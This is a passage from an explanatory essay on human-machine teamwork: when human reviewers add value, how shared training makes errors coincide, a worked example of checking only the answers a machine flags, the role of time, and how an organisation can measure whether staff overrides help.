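A person adds most when they know something the machine doesn't. A pilot may have heard a turbulence report on the radio, for example, and the New Hampshire amateurs knew a move from a correspondence chess game that standard opening books did not recommend.

Separate sources of information also make the partners' errors less likely to coincide. If a radiographer and a program study the same blurred image, the same shadow may mislead them both. A radiographer who also knows the patient's history might catch the error. Training can make the partners' errors more alike, because staff who learn a job mainly by watching a machine's recommendations may come to miss the same things it does.

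Noticing an error is harder, especially when errors are rare, and people who rely on a machine too much may stop looking. One remedy is to show the person fewer cases. Suppose the earlier machine, which gets 990 of 1,000 questions right, can flag 50 answers as doubtful, including 5 of its 10 errors. A person who corrects 40 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of the right answers would lower the score to about 974 by checking every answer, but raise it to about 991 by checking only the flagged ones.

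The gain is small, and the person never sees the other five errors. But they can wrongly change about 4 percent of the correct answers they check, instead of 0.4 percent, before checking does more harm than good. The method depends on the machine giving low confidence to the answers it gets wrong, which a brittle system fails to do. A vision program that misreads a half-hidden sign with high confidence would not flag it for review.

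This kind of teamwork depends on having enough time. The amateurs said their main weakness was very complex positions, which they could not always work out in the hour they had for a game. A driver with two seconds to correct a steering system has no time to compare options.

An organisation that already runs a human-machine team can find out whether the person is helping. It can record every machine answer that its staff change and, once the correct answer is known, count how many changes were corrections and how many were mistakes. If mistakes outnumber corrections, the staff should review fewer cases or get better information. Counting is hard when a change alters the outcome. If a pilot vetoes the machine's proposed turn north, nobody learns what the northern route would have been like, so the airline has to estimate it from weather records or a simulator.
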